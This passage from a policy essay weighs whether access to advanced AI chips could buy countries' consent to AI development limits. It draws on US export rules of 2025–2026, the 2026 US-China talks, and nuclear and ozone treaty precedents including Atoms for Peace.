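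Belfield makes access to advanced chips the main incentive in all four of his institutions. His international agency would set the standards that countries must meet to import the newest chips. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, much as the IAEA promotes nuclear medicine and power while inspecting for weapons. A government could use the same incentive at home by letting companies build large clusters only if they submitted to oversight.

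The United States briefly had a rule along these lines, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration published in January 2025. It was meant to give advanced chips and models to countries and companies that accepted certain safety and security measures, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. The rule set national limits on computing power for dozens of countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates. But a company based in one of these countries could obtain more than six times the country's limit if the Commerce Department certified the company, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025).

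The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of it, so nobody learned how many governments and companies would have accepted the terms. The rule also required much less than a treaty would. Certification covered areas such as security and dealings with embargoed countries, and no government had to stop its companies from training large models.

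More recent American policy relies on threats. The remote-access rule of November 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the Commerce Department may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. The week before, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Malaysia may have had its own reasons, but its decision is consistent with Belfield's view that countries that need chips will accept some monitoring to get them.

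### Did the 2026 talks trade chips for safety?

Chips, tariffs and AI safety came up in the same months, often between the same officials, but neither government publicly offered one in exchange for another.

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, began reviewing license applications case by case in January, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Under conditions published in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half of those to American customers, and buyers had to screen for unauthorized remote users. Washington was evidently willing to relax controls in exchange for a share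 of the revenue, but it did not ask Beijing to limit Chinese AI.

In May, Treasury Secretary Bessent was discussing AI safeguards with China, but he told CNBC that he knew nothing about H200 approvals and that the Commerce Department made those decisions, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. When he met Chinese negotiators in New York in September, the agenda included AI, tariffs and investment. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said afterward that export controls had not been on the agenda for the AI talks.

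The November rule then took away some of China's access to rented chips. Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced chips, but they had been renting them in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. A supplier now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides Chinese companies with a large amount of computing power, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The threshold equals about 750 H100s, or roughly 330 of Nvidia's newer chips according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. At 40% utilization, 750 H100s would reach MIRI's ceiling in 39 days, so the rule slows Chinese companies but is much less strict than a treaty would be.

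China's Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from the "important consensus" between Trump and Xi and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested the dispute might affect the first official dialogue on AI safety. But when Xi met Trump two days later, the Chinese account of the meeting called for cooperation on AI safety and did not mention chips. Bessent announced the understanding on military AI the following day. Beijing evidently did not insist that the rule be withdrawn before it would talk about safety.

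Washington might still soften the rule in return for Chinese commitments on AI. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS said the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent's Treasury also leads the AI talks. The trade truce expires on January 10, 2027, nine days before the public comment period on the rule closes.

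There is little sign that it plans to. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to the controversy around Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as head of Nvidia and had been the industry's leading opponent of chip controls. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that both governments might prefer to start with something easier, such as farm trade. That could build trust, but it would also use up concessions that negotiators might need for a later AI treaty.

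### Three treaties that paid

Belfield's chip agreement is modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, the treaty recognized their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and members promised to help one another obtain it. The nuclear powers also agreed to negotiate toward disarmament, but set no deadline.

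More than 180 states have joined on these terms, and only North Korea has left and built a bomb. It is hard to know how much the offer of help with reactors contributed to this success. Most members never wanted nuclear weapons, and many never built a power reactor. West Germany and Japan could have made a bomb, but American protection probably mattered more to them than help with reactors. India, which saw the treaty as a way for five countries to keep a monopoly, has never joined. A country with ambitions in AI could raise the same complaint about a council run by the United States and China.

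The clearest success is the Montreal Protocol's fund for developing countries. China and India stayed out of the 1987 agreement to limit ozone-depleting chemicals because they did not want to pay to replace them. In 1990 richer members created the fund to cover the extra costs of switching, and set aside another $80 million in its first three years in case China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. Donors and recipients have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund, and a vote passes only with a majority of each group. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion, and the world has phased out nearly all of the chemicals.

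The Montreal Protocol's fund paid for conversions that engineers could price, such as refitting a refrigerator factory, and the factory could keep making refrigerators. Nobody can price a lead in AI that way, and a development ceiling is meant to prevent companies from finding a substitute for larger models. The protocol also banned trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that refused to join, so the payment came with a penalty for staying out.

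Payment did not prevent all cheating. The fund agreed in 1999 to give China $150 million to end its production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), releasing the money in stages as production fell. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and they later traced at least 40% of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. Instruments in South Korea and Japan had detected the chemical in the air, but a secret training run releases nothing that instruments abroad could detect.

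The 1994 Agreed Framework comes closest to a bargain between enemies. North Korea froze its plutonium reactor and reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring and stopped building two larger reactors. The United States agreed to arrange for two power reactors less suited to making bombs, with a target date of 2003, and to supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year in the meantime. It also promised to move toward normal relations and to give assurances that it would not attack North Korea with nuclear weapons.

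The freeze lasted eight years, and North Korea never finished the two larger reactors. But Congress was reluctant to pay for the oil, which often arrived late, and Washington did not ease most of its trade sanctions until 2000. Workers poured the first concrete for the new reactors only in August 2002. Two months later, American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb. The oil stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in 2006 it tested a weapon.

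Each side had reason to say that the other had failed to deliver. Because the payments came in stages, the United States never handed over the reactors, which limited its losses. But the wait also gave North Korea a reason to keep an alternative to the deal. An AI treaty with payments spread over many years would face this problem whenever Congress voted on the budget.

None of these agreements paid a leading power to give up its lead. In each case, richer or stronger states paid weaker ones to forgo weapons they had not yet built or to replace chemicals that had substitutes. The United States gave up CFCs without compensation because its government had concluded that Americans would gain far more from fewer skin cancers than they would lose. Likewise, the Washington Naval Treaty saved Congress the cost of a fleet it did not want.

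These cases support offering incentives to smaller AI states, but they give much less reason to think that China could buy American consent. A leading power has accepted limits when it thought the limits themselves were worth having. This suggests that the US government's beliefs about the danger of AI would matter more to its decision than any incentive China could offer.

### Would shared computing repeat Atoms for Peace?

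Dodge and Hochberg object that offering technology in exchange for consent can spread what a treaty is supposed to control. Their example is Atoms for Peace, President Dwight Eisenhower's December 1953 proposal to share nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful purposes under international supervision. They say some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programs, and conclude that such arrangements spread a dangerous technology to countries determined to use it.

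India is the best example. In the 1950s Canada gave it a research reactor and the United States supplied the heavy water, both on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. No international inspectors monitored the reactor. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from the reactor's fuel, and described the test as peaceful.

Political scientists disagree about how common this pattern was. Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries that received more civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programs. Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that nuclear power programs had rarely led to the bomb. In his view, they gave countries useful skills but also made secret weapons programs easier to detect and left countries with more to lose from sanctions.

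Delivering AI chips to another country would carry much the same danger as delivering a reactor. If a state received 10,000 H100-equivalents and then expelled the inspectors, it could reach MIRI's ceiling in about three days. Having inspectors at the site would make that breach obvious, a safeguard Canada lacked in India, but other governments would have almost no time to respond.

Renting out computing from a monitored data center in another country avoids most of this. The customer never holds the chips, and the operator can see how many the customer is using and cut off access during a suspicious run. A ceiling would also limit what the customer could train before anyone noticed. Some knowledge would still spread, since the customer's engineers gain experience and can take home the models they are allowed to build. Even customers who only use a finished model can learn from it. Dodge and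 Hochberg think DeepSeek almost certainly trained its model on the outputs of Western ones, though Beijing has called such accusations groundless.

But the operator's ability to cut off a customer also makes rented computing a poor payment. BIS had advised that American export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. In November 2026 it asserted control over such services for Chinese companies and gave existing providers 90 days to obtain a license, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). BIS even maintains that the ban has applied since 2023, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). No treaty entitled Chinese companies to this computing power, but a government deciding whether to give up its own chips for rented ones would notice how quickly Washington changed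 the rules.

A treaty could make the offer more reliable by requiring the United States and China to agree before anyone cut off a member. Brazil would then lose its access to computing only if both thought it had cheated. This would protect Brazil from a change in US policy, but it would also let China block a cutoff when a friendly country cheated.
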